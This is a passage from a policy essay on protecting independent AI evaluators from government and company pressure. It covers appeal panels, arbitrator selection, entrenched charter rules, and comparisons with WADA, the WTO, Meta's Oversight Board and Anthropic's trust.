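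Anthropic has proposed a different protection, a right for evaluators to publish their findings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes Anthropic's June 2026 framework for regulation, under which the law would require developers to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report and could raise concerns about how the company had behaved during the review. It would generally be free to publish what it liked, except for confidential information. A company could still pick an evaluator it expected to be lenient, but readers could judge the review for themselves. California adopted no such right in either law.

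### When the government is the interested party

A licence protects an evaluator only if the government that grants it has no stake in the result. Governments buy AI for their armies and offices, and may favour some developers. This problem arose in the United States in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that set up what Latham & Watkins call a voluntary government review process for new frontier models. The order provides for access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement.

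Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The analysis concludes that the result is, in practice, a licensing system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

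The government may have had good safety reasons for each decision, and secrecy can be justified when a test shows how to build a weapon. But without a published standard, score or explanation, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted because the model was dangerous or because the company had displeased them. An evaluator whose own tests gave a different result can't tell either. The company has little recourse, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies.

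Suppose the invented body earns 70% of its $20 million budget from assessments that need a federal designation, and the army depends on Company A's system. Officials want the system's score raised from 38 to 55. They could withdraw the designation, which would cost the body $14 million a year. Its $20 million reserve would replace that income for about 17 months, but a court dispute could take longer.

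Officials could also revoke the security clearances that evaluators need to test for some biological and cyber dangers. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally leave decisions about clearances to the executive branch. Officials could instead pressure the people an evaluator relies on. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it. The Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. An evaluator could rely on the same principle if officials threatened its insurer or bank. But an appeals court later ruled that the regulator was immune from damages, so an evaluator may find it hard to get compensation.

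The treatment of law firms in 2025 shows both the value and the limits of formal rights. President Trump issued orders against several firms that restricted their access to government buildings and contracts and suspended lawyers' clearances. Four firms sued, among them WilmerHale, which had investigated the World Bank's rankings. District judges struck down all four orders, and the government appealed. Nine other firms reached agreements with the administration, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work. Most of the firms that came under pressure didn't want to risk a lawsuit, and an assessment body with a $20 million budget would have far less money to fight one.

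Constitutional rights therefore need support from ordinary rules. A statute on designation should list the grounds for revocation and exclude the content of an evaluator's findings from them. It should also keep the designation in force until a judge has ruled, except in cases of fraud or a serious leak. The people who decide on designations should not work for the department that buys the system. After *Slaughter*, Congress can't easily give the decision to federal officials whom the president may not dismiss, so an independent court matters more.

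An evaluator can also avoid depending on one government. If it held federal and California designations and was also recognized in Europe, no single authority could close it. Its charter might limit income that depends on any one government's approval to 40% of the total, or $8 million, so that a one-year reserve could cover the loss of that income for two and a half years. This will be hard for a new body, and governments in a dispute with each other may not accept an evaluator that serves both.

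Congress could weaken this protection. ML Strategies reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would require frontier developers to obtain audits from designated IVOs and would suspend for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. National audits would end the mismatch between Illinois and California, but if the suspension covered state audit laws, evaluators would depend more on federal approval. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. The final bill could similarly protect evaluators from government retaliation.

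Companies also need protection from the government. Officials who dislike a company can encourage a friendly evaluator to fail its model, then cite the score as grounds for keeping the model off the market. Any order that blocks a release should therefore rest on a finding by an evaluator that the department issuing the order did not choose, and the company should have seen the finding and had a chance to answer it. Where national security requires secrecy, a judge with a clearance can read the full finding, and the public can at least learn which standard the government applied and whether the system met it.

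## Binding resolution of disputes over scores

A company that can't get a wrong score corrected has good reason to lobby, sue or withdraw access instead. Suppose the invented body gives a 38 to a company whose system deserves a 55, and an appeal costing $1 million has an 80% chance of correcting the score. With $400 million at stake, the appeal has an expected benefit of $320 million, compared with $20 million for a pressure campaign that has a 5% chance of success.

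A company that deserves its score of 38 should have almost no chance of winning an appeal, so it may still prefer to pressure the evaluator. But once outsiders have reviewed and confirmed the score, the company will find it harder to convince customers, judges or ministers that the evaluator was biased. The procedure protects both sides only if its final decision is binding on both the evaluator and the company.

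### The appeals that exist today

Inspection and certification bodies in other industries follow appeal rules set by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In March, ISO (2026) published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, its standard for inspection bodies. According to the *Specific Accreditation Guidance ISO IEC 17020 2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, an Australian accreditation body, inspection bodies must now publish a description of their appeals process, which they previously had to supply only on request. Somebody who took no part in the disputed decision must make or approve the decision on the appeal, and the appeal must not lead to discriminatory action.

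The ISO standard for product certifiers adds a waiting period. Nobody who has worked for the client or advised it in the past two years may approve the outcome of its appeal, according to a checklist that reproduces the rule from IECEx, which runs a certification scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres. The certifier NQA's *Appeals Process* requires that its "Independent Person" have had no direct involvement in auditing or certifying the appellant for 12 months.

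Some of these rules already apply to AI. A company can get a certificate for its AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for managing AI risks. According to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation board NABCB, certifiers must name the auditors early enough for the client to object, try to resolve disagreements about the evidence, record those that remain, and explain the appeals process at the closing meeting. But the certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so a company whose model scores 38 could still hold one.

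ISO appeals also stay inside the body that made the decision. Bureau Veritas' *Complaints and Appeals* quotes ISO's definition of an appeal as a request to a body to reconsider its own decision. A colleague of the original assessor can catch honest mistakes, but has the same employer and may have the same reasons to defend the score or placate an important client.

No frontier AI evaluator appears to offer an appeal to an outside panel whose decision binds it. SecureBio lets developers comment on drafts, and in Transluce's pilot disagreements go up through OpenAI's own hierarchy. The arbitration authority and review panel that Kalkar and colleagues suggest are still proposals. The EU's AI Act requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends complaints processes, whistleblower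 protection and disciplinary measures, but does not call for appeals over scores.

### Company A's appeal

The invented body could add an appeal to its redaction timetable, which counts working days from the day it sends Company A the draft.

1. Factual correction: by day 10 the company points out errors in the draft, and by day 15 the body answers each one.
2. Publication: on day 20 the body publishes the score. If the company intends to appeal, the report says so next to the score.
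3. Internal review: by day 30 the company lists each mark it disputes, with its evidence. By day 50 a reviewer who took no part in the assessment decides and gives reasons.
4. Outside panel: by day 60 either the company or the assessors can take the reviewer's decision to a panel of three arbitrators, who must rule by day 110.
5. Correction: by day 115 the body publishes the ruling and corrects the score wherever it appears.

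Suppose the draft gave Company A a 36. The company notices that the body left out two points when it added up the marks, so the published score is 38. The internal reviewer agrees that a grader misread several answers, and the score rises to 40. The panel then finds that the body ran one test on an outdated version of the system. Repeating that test adds five points, which makes the final score 45. Company A still fails, but it has gained nine points without putting pressure on anyone. If the grader's mistake also affected other companies, the body must correct their scores too.

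The developer should be able to appeal even if it never agreed to the assessment. Inspection bodies have faced a similar question because the maker of an item is often not the customer who ordered the inspection. European Accreditation (2012) concluded that both the party that paid for the inspection and the party directly affected by the decision could appeal. By the same reasoning, the developers of the three Chinese models that METR tested on its own initiative should be able to appeal.

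Publication should not wait for the panel. Waiting from day 20 to day 110 would delay the score by 18 weeks, which at $7.7 million a week would be worth about $139 million to Company A. If an appeal could delay publication that long, every company with a low score would appeal. Publishing before the panel rules hurts the company that deserved a 55, which loses the same $139 million before the panel clears it. An exception for obvious mistakes would reduce the harm. For example, if the company can show by day 15 that the body tested the wrong product, one arbitrator could postpone publication for up to four weeks.

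### What the panel may review

The panel could check only whether the body followed its own plan, correct marks that are clearly wrong, or score the whole system afresh.

Fresh scoring gives the company a second attempt at passing. Suppose a system has a true quality of 47 and its scores vary around this with a standard deviation of 6 points. It has a 31% chance of reaching the pass mark of 50 on the first assessment. If it gets a second assessment after failing the first, and the new score replaces the old one, its overall chance of passing rises to 52%. Averaging the two scores instead reduces this to about 38%. The second set of evaluators is also no more likely to be right than the first, unless it has more time or expertise.

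A panel that reviewed only procedure would avoid this problem, but it would leave the company with no remedy when an evaluator followed every step of a plan and still marked a correct answer wrong.

The best default standard of review is clear error. The arbitrators would change a mark only if no competent evaluator could have given it on the evidence, and would order the evaluation body to repeat any test it had run incorrectly. They would inspect any held-out test items on the company's behalf. They would not change the scoring weights or the pass mark, because the body fixed these before testing and applied them to everyone. A company that dislikes either can argue for a change in the next version of the method.

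However, the clear-error standard might not have caught any of the changes that raised China's score at the World Bank, because each was easy to defend. The panel should therefore be stricter about procedure than about individual marks. If the log shows that someone outside the scoring team asked for a change, the evaluation body should have to prove that the evidence alone justified it.

The burden of proof should depend on the dispute. A company that disputes a score should have to show that the score is wrong, because it knows its own system best. But if the evaluator lowered the score because it believes the company trained its model on the test questions, the evaluator should have to prove that accusation.

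### WADA v. RUSADA

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had to do this in its largest dispute with Russia. WADA maintains the anti-doping code that sports bodies around the world have signed, including the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA). In 2015, after an inquiry into widespread doping, WADA found RUSADA in breach of the code. WADA readmitted RUSADA in September 2018 on the condition that RUSADA deliver authentic data from Moscow's anti-doping laboratory by the end of the year.

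*World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), an award by the Court of Arbitration for Sport, describes what followed. In January 2019 WADA's experts copied more than 23 terabytes of data. They concluded that somebody had deleted records, backdated files and removed commands from the computer's logs. On 9 December 2019 WADA declared RUSADA in breach again and proposed four years of sanctions against Russian sport. RUSADA disputed this on 27 December. Under WADA's rules, the sanctions could then take effect only if WADA took the case to the court, a private tribunal in Lausanne, and won.

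Each side named one arbitrator, and those two chose a president from a special list that the court had drawn up. Within about four weeks, the two agencies and Russia's Olympic and Paralympic committees filed seven challenges to the arbitrators or to the way the panel was formed, none of which removed anyone. RUSADA's side also objected that the court wouldn't explain how it had compiled the list. The panel replied that the court had no duty to explain, and that its silence didn't make everyone on the list biased. This is a weakness in the system, because a party can't easily rule out bias in the list without knowing how it was compiled.

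The file grew to more than 48,000 pages. After a four-day hearing in November 2020, the panel ruled on 17 December that Russian authorities had manipulated the data extensively. The standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, so WADA had to show that its account was more likely than not. Nobody had accused RUSADA of altering the data, but the rules made it liable for failing to deliver authentic data, regardless of fault.

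But the panel cut the sanctions from four years to two. WADA's standard penalties for such a breach were shorter, and WADA had confirmed that it wanted the sanctions to cover only one summer and one winter Games. The panel also had to consider whether the sanctions as a whole were proportionate. It let athletes wear Russia's national colours, exempted the Youth Olympics because those athletes were very unlikely to have taken part in the old doping schemes, and shortened the list of officials whom events had to exclude.

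WADA's president said it was "pleased to have won this landmark case", according to KVIA's *Russia's doping ban reduced to two years*, and Daily Sabah reported that the Russians also presented the reduction as a win. WADA lost less than the headlines suggested, because the pandemic had moved the Tokyo Olympics to 2021 and a two-year ban still covered both those Games and the Beijing Winter Games of February 2022.

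The court had no authority over the Russian government. Its award worked because the other sports bodies that had signed the code were obliged to carry it out, for example by refusing to accredit Russian ministers at the Games. An award about an AI score also needs other institutions to carry it out. Any law, insurance policy or purchasing rule that requires a pass should refer to the score as it stands after the panel's ruling, so that nobody can rely on the old one.

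The case also shows the danger of letting a long dispute delay the consequences. Just over a year passed between WADA's notice and the award, and the sanctions ran only from the date of the award. If Company A's score stayed secret for that long, the company would avoid the whole $400 million loss.

The panel could reduce the sanctions that WADA sought but not increase them, so RUSADA risked little more than costs by contesting them. The invented body's panel should be able to raise or lower disputed marks. If Company A challenges ten marks and the panel finds that two were too low and one too high, it should change all three. Marks that nobody has challenged should stay as they are, or companies with good grounds for an appeal might be afraid to bring one.

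The assessed party's managers may not be the ones who decide whether to contest a sanction. RUSADA's director, Yuriy Ganus, had spoken openly about doping in Russia and was reluctant to contest the sanctions. He lost his job in August 2020, officially because he had spent too much of the agency's money on taxis. Play the Game (2020), an initiative that campaigns for ethics in sport, regards the true reason as an open question.

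### How the WTO lost its appeals body

The World Trade Organization's binding system for settling disputes worked for more than 20 years, until one dissatisfied member stopped it. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case. The panel's report becomes binding unless all the members reject it or one of the parties appeals. Appeals went to the Appellate Body, which assigned three of its seven members to each case.

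The WTO's members fill seats on its Appellate Body by consensus, so a single country can block every appointment. The United States began to do so in 2017. The terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one member when each appeal required three. By the end of 2020 all seven seats were empty. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration kept the policy it inherited from President Trump.

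A country that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which now has no members, and the ruling can't become binding while the appeal is pending. The European Union dates the loss of guaranteed binding dispute settlement to 11 December 2019 (EEAS, *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting*, 2026). The United States appealed against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits in February, at about the time it blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time, according to Kanth (*In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

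By 24 November 2026, the proposal to fill the empty seats on the WTO's Appellate Body had been presented 102 times, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Colombia presented it on behalf of 132 members, and the United States alone was able to block it.

In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the US government argues that the Appellate Body made new rules instead of applying the agreed ones, and so imposed obligations on the country that Congress had never approved. It says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. An appeals body that exceeds its powers is a real danger, and the WTO's members had no practical way to correct one because they normally decide by consensus. But the American remedy also deprives every other member of a final ruling, including those that have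 nothing to do with the US complaint.

As a substitute, some World Trade Organization members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The arrangement doesn't cover disputes with the United States, which hasn't joined. In October 2026 the members discussed making panel reports final, which would at least remove the option of appealing to an appeals body that has no judges.

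### Choosing the arbitrators

The WTO's history is a reason not to give any party a veto over appointments to the invented body. The charter could have two outside institutions choose a list of 15 arbitrators for single six-year terms and publish their reasons for each choice. Three arbitrators would be drawn by lot for each case, including at least one person who has run AI evaluations and one lawyer. Company A and the assessors could object to an arbitrator because of a specific tie, but couldn't name a replacement.

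When each side names an arbitrator, as in the sports court, the loser may accept the result more readily because someone it trusted took part. But each side then looks for a sympathetic arbitrator, so the president effectively decides the case. A draw by lot also gives the parties less to dispute, though a company that wants delay can still challenge whoever is drawn. The charter should have another member of the list decide each challenge within five days, while the case continues.

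The charter also needs a rule for vacancies. Any seat still empty after 60 days should be filled by lot from among the nominees, the method also used for the board. If the list still can't supply three arbitrators, an established arbitration institution should appoint them within ten days. The charter should state expressly that arbitrators whose terms expire will finish their cases, because the Appellate Body let its members do so under a rule it had written itself, and this became one of the American complaints. The published score should stand until a panel rules, so that nobody can gain by leaving the panel empty.

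A dissatisfied party also needs a legitimate way to complain about the panel. Every three years, an outside reviewer could examine a sample of the panel's rulings and report publicly on whether the panel had stayed within its powers. The board could then clarify the rules for future cases, but not reopen old ones. Because the board could also use a clarification to weaken the panel, the rules that create the panel need to be harder to amend than ordinary rules.

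### The one-sided appeal

Even a neutral panel can bias the scores as a whole, because it hears only the cases that somebody brings. Suppose an evaluator has issued 100 scores, of which 10 are too low and 10 are too high. Companies appeal the low ones, and the panel corrects 8 of them, but no company appeals a score that is too high. That leaves 2 scores too low and 10 too high.

The appeals have made the scores more accurate by cutting the number of errors from 20 to 12. But the errors used to cancel out on average, and now 10 of the 12 favour the company. If each error is 10 points, the average score is (10 × 10 − 2 × 10) / 100 = 0.8 points too high. This bias may grow, because assessors who learn that a panel will overturn them only for being too strict may start giving companies the benefit of the doubt.

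ISO's rules contain this bias. Under the definition Bureau Veritas quotes, only the organisation that provides the object of the assessment, or is itself the object, can appeal. Everyone else can only complain. Under the inspection standard, a complaint gets a response and someone uninvolved normally resolves it, but the body has no duty to reconsider the decision.

One remedy is to let third parties appeal. In sport, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) can challenge decisions it considers too lenient. In 2019 a panel of the world swimming federation cleared the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang of breaking anti-doping rules during a drug test. WADA appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for eight years, although he later won a new hearing and got a shorter ban.

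WADA has experts and a duty to act, while most users of an AI system have neither. A user with $20 at stake won't pay for an appeal, and can't see the evidence that would show whether the score was too high. A rival that stands to gain $200 million from Company A's failure will pay, but might appeal only to cause trouble or to learn trade secrets. The charter could let third parties apply for permission to appeal, and one arbitrator would decide whether they had raised serious doubt about the score. The panel would examine any secret evidence without showing it to the third parties.

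Another remedy is to re-examine a random sample of scores, as in Gujarat. If a separate team repeats 20 of the 100 assessments and corrects every error it finds, it will on average remove 2 of the 10 high errors and 0.4 of the 2 low ones. This may deter deliberate leniency, but it corrects too few errors to restore the balance between high and low errors.

Random checks can also show whether scores lean in one direction, though not very precisely. With a standard deviation of 6 points on each assessment, the average difference across 20 repeats has a margin of error of almost 4 points. The body would probably notice a bias of 5 points but not one of 0.8.

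A better remedy might be a public advocate, an officer with a fixed term and full access to the evidence who appeals scores that look too high. If the advocate were as successful as the companies, the panel would correct 8 scores that were too high as well as 8 that were too low.

| Who can start a review | Too low | Too high | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Companies | 2 | 10 | +0.8 points |
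| Companies and third parties, who correct 3 high scores | 2 | 7 | +0.5 points |
| Companies, plus 20 random re-examinations | 1.6 | 8 | +0.6 points |
| Companies and an equally successful public advocate | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row is optimistic. Company A knows its system better than any advocate could, and has far more money to find mistakes. An advocate might also bring weak cases to justify the job. Companies should therefore have the same right to reply when an advocate appeals as assessors have when a company appeals, and random re-examination should continue as a check on both.

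The body does about ten assessments a year at $2 million each, so repeating a fifth of them would cost $4 million, or 20% of its budget. It could save money by having the second team re-mark the original transcripts, and repeating the tests only when the two sets of marks differ widely.

### Appeals meant to exhaust the evaluator

A company can also appeal without expecting to win, to use up the evaluator's time and money. WADA told the sports court that the Russian case was "a huge drain on its precious resources". By September 2019, before the arbitration began, its investigators had spent at least 6,000 hours and $1.27 million on the Moscow data.

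Suppose each appeal costs the invented body $600,000. If all ten companies it assesses in a year appeal, it will spend $6 million, or 30% of its budget. It might then avoid giving low scores because it can't afford to defend them.

Making the loser pay solves part of this problem. Company A would deposit $1 million to cover the panel's fees and the body's reasonable costs, and would get it back if the panel found an error that mattered. If eight of the ten appeals failed, the body would pay its own costs in only two, for a total of $1.2 million. Companies with little money could ask for a smaller deposit, since otherwise only rich developers could get their scores corrected.

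The body should also keep careful records of its time. WADA estimated that its investigation had cost about $2 million by February 2020, but it gave no detailed evidence for the later spending, so the sports court ordered RUSADA to contribute only the documented $1.27 million.

A cost of $1 million won't deter Company A, so the charter also has to limit the size of an appeal. It could allow one appeal for each finding, with up to 50 pages of argument, and let the panel dismiss a hopeless case within ten days. The company could use new evidence only if it couldn't have supplied that evidence during the assessment. Without this rule, it could withhold its records from the evaluator and then show the panel only the favourable ones.

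These limits could hurt a company with a complicated but valid complaint, so the panel should be able to extend them if it gives its reasons. The evaluator must also face a penalty for delay. If it misses the deadline for internal review, Company A should be able to go straight to the panel without paying a deposit.

### Secrecy, repeat players and the courts

Many lawyers distrust arbitration because it is usually private. In *The Corporate Contract and Shareholder Arbitration*, Manesh and Grundfest (2023) oppose forcing shareholders of American public companies to arbitrate their claims, partly because this would shield managers from accountability. They cite scholars who object to arbitration's confidentiality and point out that journalists learn much of what they know about corporate misconduct from court cases. Private hearings could hide AI failures too. If Company A's monitoring software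 missed seven of ten attacks, for example, the people the system endangers might not learn the details.

The sports court held its hearing on Russia in private because RUSADA and the Russian committees objected to a public one. It also announced the result before it released the full 186-page decision. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that the sports court should have given the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein the public hearing she requested. Hearings on AI scores should be open except when the panel discusses trade secrets, held-out test items or dangerous details. The panel should publish its reasons with its decision, under the same redaction rules as the original report.

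Critics also worry about repeat players, parties that appear before the same arbitrators so often that the arbitrators have a reason to please them. In disputes over AI scores, the most likely repeat player is the evaluator, because it takes part in every case while a given company may appear only once. If the evaluator chose the arbitrators or set their pay, companies would be right to distrust the panel. Choosing arbitrators by lot and limiting them to a single term also reduces this risk. An outside institution should hold the panel's money and pay arbitrators the same fee whoever wins.

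Arbitration binds only those who agree to it. As Manesh and Grundfest explain, the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes American courts enforce arbitration clauses, applies only where the parties have an agreement. Company A therefore has to accept arbitration in its access agreement, because a clause in the body's charter is not enough to bind it. A developer that never signed such an agreement can still choose to appeal, but it can also sue.

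Courts have enforced arbitration clauses even in standard contracts that one side could not negotiate. A developer might put such a clause in its terms of use and invoke it against an evaluator that tests its model through an ordinary account. The evaluator would then have to defend itself in private, before arbitrators chosen under the developer's rules.

A court should be able to set an award aside if somebody bribed an arbitrator, an arbitrator was biased, or the panel refused to hear important evidence or decided something outside its powers. These are roughly the grounds in American law, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that the parties can't add to them under the Federal Arbitration Act. A judge can't normally cancel an award because the arbitrators misjudged the facts. This makes awards final, but Company A may have no remedy if the panel makes an honest mistake about its score.

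Swiss courts apply similarly narrow grounds to the sports court's awards. In December 2020 they set aside Sun Yang's eight-year ban because the panel's president had posted derogatory tweets about some Chinese people. A new panel heard the case and banned him for four years and three months.

Courts may review an arbitration award more closely when a party had no real choice about arbitration. In a 2025 football case, the EU's Court of Justice held that courts in member states must be able to check awards by the Court of Arbitration for Sport against fundamental rules of EU law. An AI company that can't sell its system without a passing score has little more choice than a football club, so a panel that decides disputes over scores in Europe should expect the same scrutiny.

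## Entrenched provisions and how they can be defeated

If Company A can't overturn its score of 38, it can still try to change the rules before its next assessment. A board that has come to favour the company could give assessed parties a veto over reports, shorten members' terms or abolish the arbitration panel. An entrenched provision makes this harder because the body can change it only under stricter conditions than apply to the charter's other rules.

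### What to lock and what to leave open

A rule is worth locking if an assessed party would gain by changing it and the right answer is unlikely to change as AI does. Six rules fit this description:

- The purpose, which is to test AI systems and publish accurate findings. Without a lock, the board could turn the body into a consultancy for the companies it assesses.
- The funding floor. A charter can't make anyone donate, but it can stop the board from spending the reserve or accepting a budget below a set level. A floor of $20 million should rise with inflation, because at 3% a year it would otherwise lose about a quarter of its value in ten years.
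- Tenure, including the number of seats, the length of terms and the grounds for removal.
- The right to publish the score and the general nature of each finding by a fixed deadline.
- Appeals. This lock mainly protects companies, since a board hostile to them might want to abolish the panel.
- The amendment rule itself.

Test methods should stay easy to change, because a set of tests that separated careful developers from careless ones in 2024 may be useless for a model released in late 2026. Computing budgets, weights and fees may also become outdated.

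The pass mark is harder to protect because it may need to change as tests do. But an ordinary majority that lowered it from 50 to 35 would let Company A pass without amending any entrenched provision. The charter can leave the number open to change and entrench the procedure for changing it, including the rule that protects assessments already under way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also makes some of its rules harder to change than others. A single member state can block an amendment to the treaty by voting against it, but technical changes to the annexes can pass if the executive council recommends them and no state objects within 90 days. In 2019 the members used this simpler procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals.

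### The arithmetic of a nine-seat board

The most common way to entrench a provision is to require a supermajority to change it. If a board has n seats and a change needs t votes, anyone who wants to control the board needs t seats to rewrite the provision and n − t + 1 seats to block everyone else from changing it.

On the invented board, where three seats come up every two years, a party trying to capture the board can defeat a six-vote rule by filling the seats in two rounds. Defeating a seven-vote rule requires a third round, which takes two years longer. But the seven-vote rule also makes repairs easier to block, because blocking one takes only three seats, a single round, instead of four. For instance, a company that filled one round of seats could stop the board from closing a loophole in the conflict-of-interest rules.

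Suppose the captor has a 30% chance of winning each round, and wins all three seats or none. The table shows its chances over the next three rounds.

| Votes needed for a change | Chance that the captor can rewrite the rule | Chance that it can block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 22% | 22% |
| Six | 22% | 22% |
| Seven | 3% | 66% |
| Six, plus an outside guardian's consent | 2% | 29% |

A six-vote rule is no better than a simple majority against a captor that wins whole rounds. It helps when the captor wins only part of a round and cannot get past five seats. A seven-vote rule is much better at preventing a takeover, but it makes a blockade three times as likely.

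The guardian in the last row is an institution, such as a scientific academy, that the board doesn't appoint and that must agree to any change to a locked rule. If the captor has a 10% chance of controlling it, the guardian protects the charter about as well as a seventh vote would, with less than half the risk of a blockade. These figures assume that the captor's chances of controlling the board and the guardian are unrelated. A government that can fill board seats may well have influence over the national academy too, so the guardian should have different funders and appointers from the board. It also needs a named substitute in case it closes or stops responding.

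Another device requires two votes separated by time. Sweden's parliament must normally approve a constitutional amendment twice, in the same words, with a general election in between. The delay gives outsiders time to notice a bad change, and the election gives voters a chance to remove the legislators who supported it.

On the invented board, a captor wouldn't lose any votes to a two-year delay under the six-vote rule. It holds six seats two years after its first win, and none of them expires for another four years. Under the seven-vote rule, the captor needs four years to collect enough seats, and the first three expire two years later. A delay of just over two years would therefore force it to win at least one seat in a fourth round. Under either rule, the delay would give journalists and users time to object, but it would also hold up honest repairs for just as long.

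### Locks in British company law

Section 22 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* lets a company set stricter conditions for changing chosen articles than a special resolution, which needs three quarters of the votes cast. *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, a guide by the law firm Myerson, gives the consent of a third party as an example. A British evaluator could therefore require a guardian's consent to change those articles.

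An entrenched article can still be changed if all the company's members agree, or if a court or other authority with the power to alter the articles does so. In many non-profit companies, the board members are the only members. If the hypothetical board is set up this way, its nine members could unanimously delete the rule that requires the guardian's consent. To prevent this, the founders can make the guardian a tenth member, so that its agreement is also needed, but they would also have to entrench the rules on admitting and expelling members.

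If a company's articles can be changed only by three quarters of the votes cast, and nine members vote, a change needs seven votes. Three members can therefore block a change to any article, just as they could under an explicit seven-vote rule. For this reason, test methods belong in a separate rulebook that the board can change by a simple majority.

Section 22, as Parliament passed it, let a company add an entrenched provision only when it was formed or, later, with every member's agreement. But ministers left out this restriction when they brought the rest of the section into force in 2009. An existing evaluator can therefore probably add an entrenched provision by special resolution. A captor with seven of the nine votes could do the same, and might use the provision to protect its own changes from being reversed.

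### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on its social networks. Like an evaluator that depends on company fees, it judges the company that pays for it. In October 2019 Facebook, as Meta was then called, put the Board's money into a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Business Law Today (2019) explains that Delaware law lets the founder of such a trust divide the trustees' powers and change, or in some cases remove, their fiduciary duties if the purpose requires it. A trust's strength therefore depends on its terms.

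Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) makes the trust irrevocable in one clause and sets out how to amend it in the next. "Irrevocable" means that Meta can't cancel the trust and take its money back, but the terms can still change. The Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), made by all six individual trustees, lists three earlier amendments, all from 2020. There is no sign that these amendments weakened the Board.

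The Board's own charter is harder to change. Under Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019), an amendment needs Meta's consent and majorities of both the individual trustees and the Board's members. Meta can't rewrite the charter alone, but it can veto any change that would give the Board more power over the company. An evaluator shouldn't give the companies it assesses such a veto, but it should let them comment on proposed amendments.

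The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) rank its four governing documents in order of precedence: the trust agreement, the LLC agreement, the charter and the bylaws. A lock on the charter would offer little protection if someone could contradict the charter by amending a higher document more easily. An evaluator with several founding documents should put its locked rules in the highest one.

Meta also decides how long to fund the Board. It committed $130 million at the start and has since added more. In May 2026 it promised enough to keep the Board running through 2028 but did not disclose the amount (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). Meta could end the Board's work without amending anything by letting the money run out.

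### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general govern developers, not evaluators. Evaluators can still learn from them, because both try to protect a public purpose from people with billions of dollars at stake.

Anthropic's trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company describes the arrangement as an experiment that should be hard to undo but is unlikely to be right on the first try. It therefore included "failsafe" provisions. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), there were three ways to amend the trust:

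- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time.

Anthropic's description gives no figures for these supermajorities. Critics found the third route worrying, and the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also pointed out that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, while the public, which the trust is meant to benefit, cannot. The company argues that somebody has to be able to correct the trustees if they make serious mistakes.

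The balance of power changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for the sale, gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters and creates employee shares that can vote only on "certain limited matters". *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people the trust is supposed to restrain can remove that restraint, provided they agree among themselves.

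Outsiders could judge little of this for most of the trust's existence. On 22 October 2026, four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust's governing terms were still undisclosed. An evaluator should publish its amendment rules from the start so that everyone knows who could change them.

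Evaluators could copy the idea of disinterested trustees who choose most of the board. They shouldn't copy the stockholders' override, because an evaluator's nearest equivalent to stockholders is its funders, and some of them may have a stake in its scores. A court or an outside guardian can correct bad trustees instead. Evaluators also shouldn't copy the trustees' renewable one-year terms, because the trustees elect one another and those who want to stay have to please the others.

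Anthropic's structure also has a useful fallback. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if the trust's shares passed to somebody with no commitment to the company's mission. An evaluator's charter could similarly state that its duties still apply if it loses its guardian.

### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

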